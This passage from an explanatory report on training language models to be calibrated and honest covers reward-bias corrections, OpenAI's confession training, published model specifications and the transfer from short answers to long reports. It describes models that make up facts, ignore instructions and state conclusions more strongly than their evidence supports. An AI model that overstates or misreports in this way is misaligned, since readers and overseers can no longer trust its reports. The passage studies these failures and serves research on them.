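The second test is the most informative. A model that always says "may" could look well calibrated on a set of weakly supported claims, but it would use the same word for both versions of the evidence.

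After correcting a bias in a reward, a developer has to examine what the model writes once trained, including traits that the reward didn't target, such as length, stated confidence and a tendency to agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on a fixed collection of texts can show whether such a correction improved the trained model or shifted it to a different fault, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

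### Confessions

Another approach is to leave the answer as it is and train the model to report the answer's faults separately. OpenAI researchers describe this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After the model answers, it is asked for a full account, called a confession, of whether the answer followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

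The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it for problems such as making up facts and ignoring instructions. When its answer had one of these problems, the model often admitted it in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

For a research report, the developer could ask the model to confess by listing every conclusion that is stronger than the body allows and quoting the passage that limits it. Unlike the consistency reward, this would give the model no reason to remove a caveat from the body to make its conclusion look better. But a reader who sees only the summary would still be misled unless the developer used the confession to revise the report. The model also can't list an overstatement it doesn't detect.

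### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* say the model should express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does. They also roughly rank the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

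This is the opposite of what Fein and colleagues' reward models did with wrong answers, but the order alone doesn't give a model an incentive to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes earn 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. If the answer has a chance *c* of being right, a confident answer averages 4*c* − 2 points and a hedged one averages 2*c* − 1. Hedging is therefore never the best choice, because the confident answer earns more when *c* is above 50% and giving no answer earns more than either when *c* is below 50%.

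If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of 2, a confident answer averages 6*c* − 4. Hedging is then best when the chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. A developer who wants a model to hedge therefore has to penalize confident errors disproportionately.

In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. Claude's reasoning can be exploratory, but the final answer should follow on from it, and the reasoning should reflect the real basis for the answer. A conclusion that hid a doubt left unresolved in the reasoning would fall short of that aim. These documents describe what the two companies want, but models from both still overstated their sources in many of the conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues checked.

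### From short answers to long reports

Most calibration training uses short answers because a program can mark them. There is little evidence that the benefits would carry over to long reports. RLCR improved calibration on new kinds of questions, but those also had short answers, and much of the calibration error remained. LoVeC's benefits carried over from long descriptions to short trivia answers, but a developer training on short answers would need them to carry over from short answers to long ones.

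There are reasons to expect the transfer to be poor. Yang and colleagues' trained models often hedged a fact in a short answer and stated it flatly in a long one, or the reverse. A model could likewise learn to give an honest percentage when asked for one and still write "clearly" in the last line of a report. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the length penalty sharply reduced accuracy on open trivia questions but left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, so the measured effect of training can differ even between two kinds of short question. AbstentionBench found that training on verifiable answers can make models less willing to abstain.

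Writing a report's conclusion also takes skills that short answers don't require. The model has to remember a limitation from many pages earlier, notice when two sources share the same data and limit a claim to the group studied. A confidence reward on trivia questions doesn't teach any of these skills. To find out how much short-answer training carries over to reports, a developer could train one copy of a model on short answers and another on whole reports, then compare how closely their conclusions match the evidence in reports on new questions.
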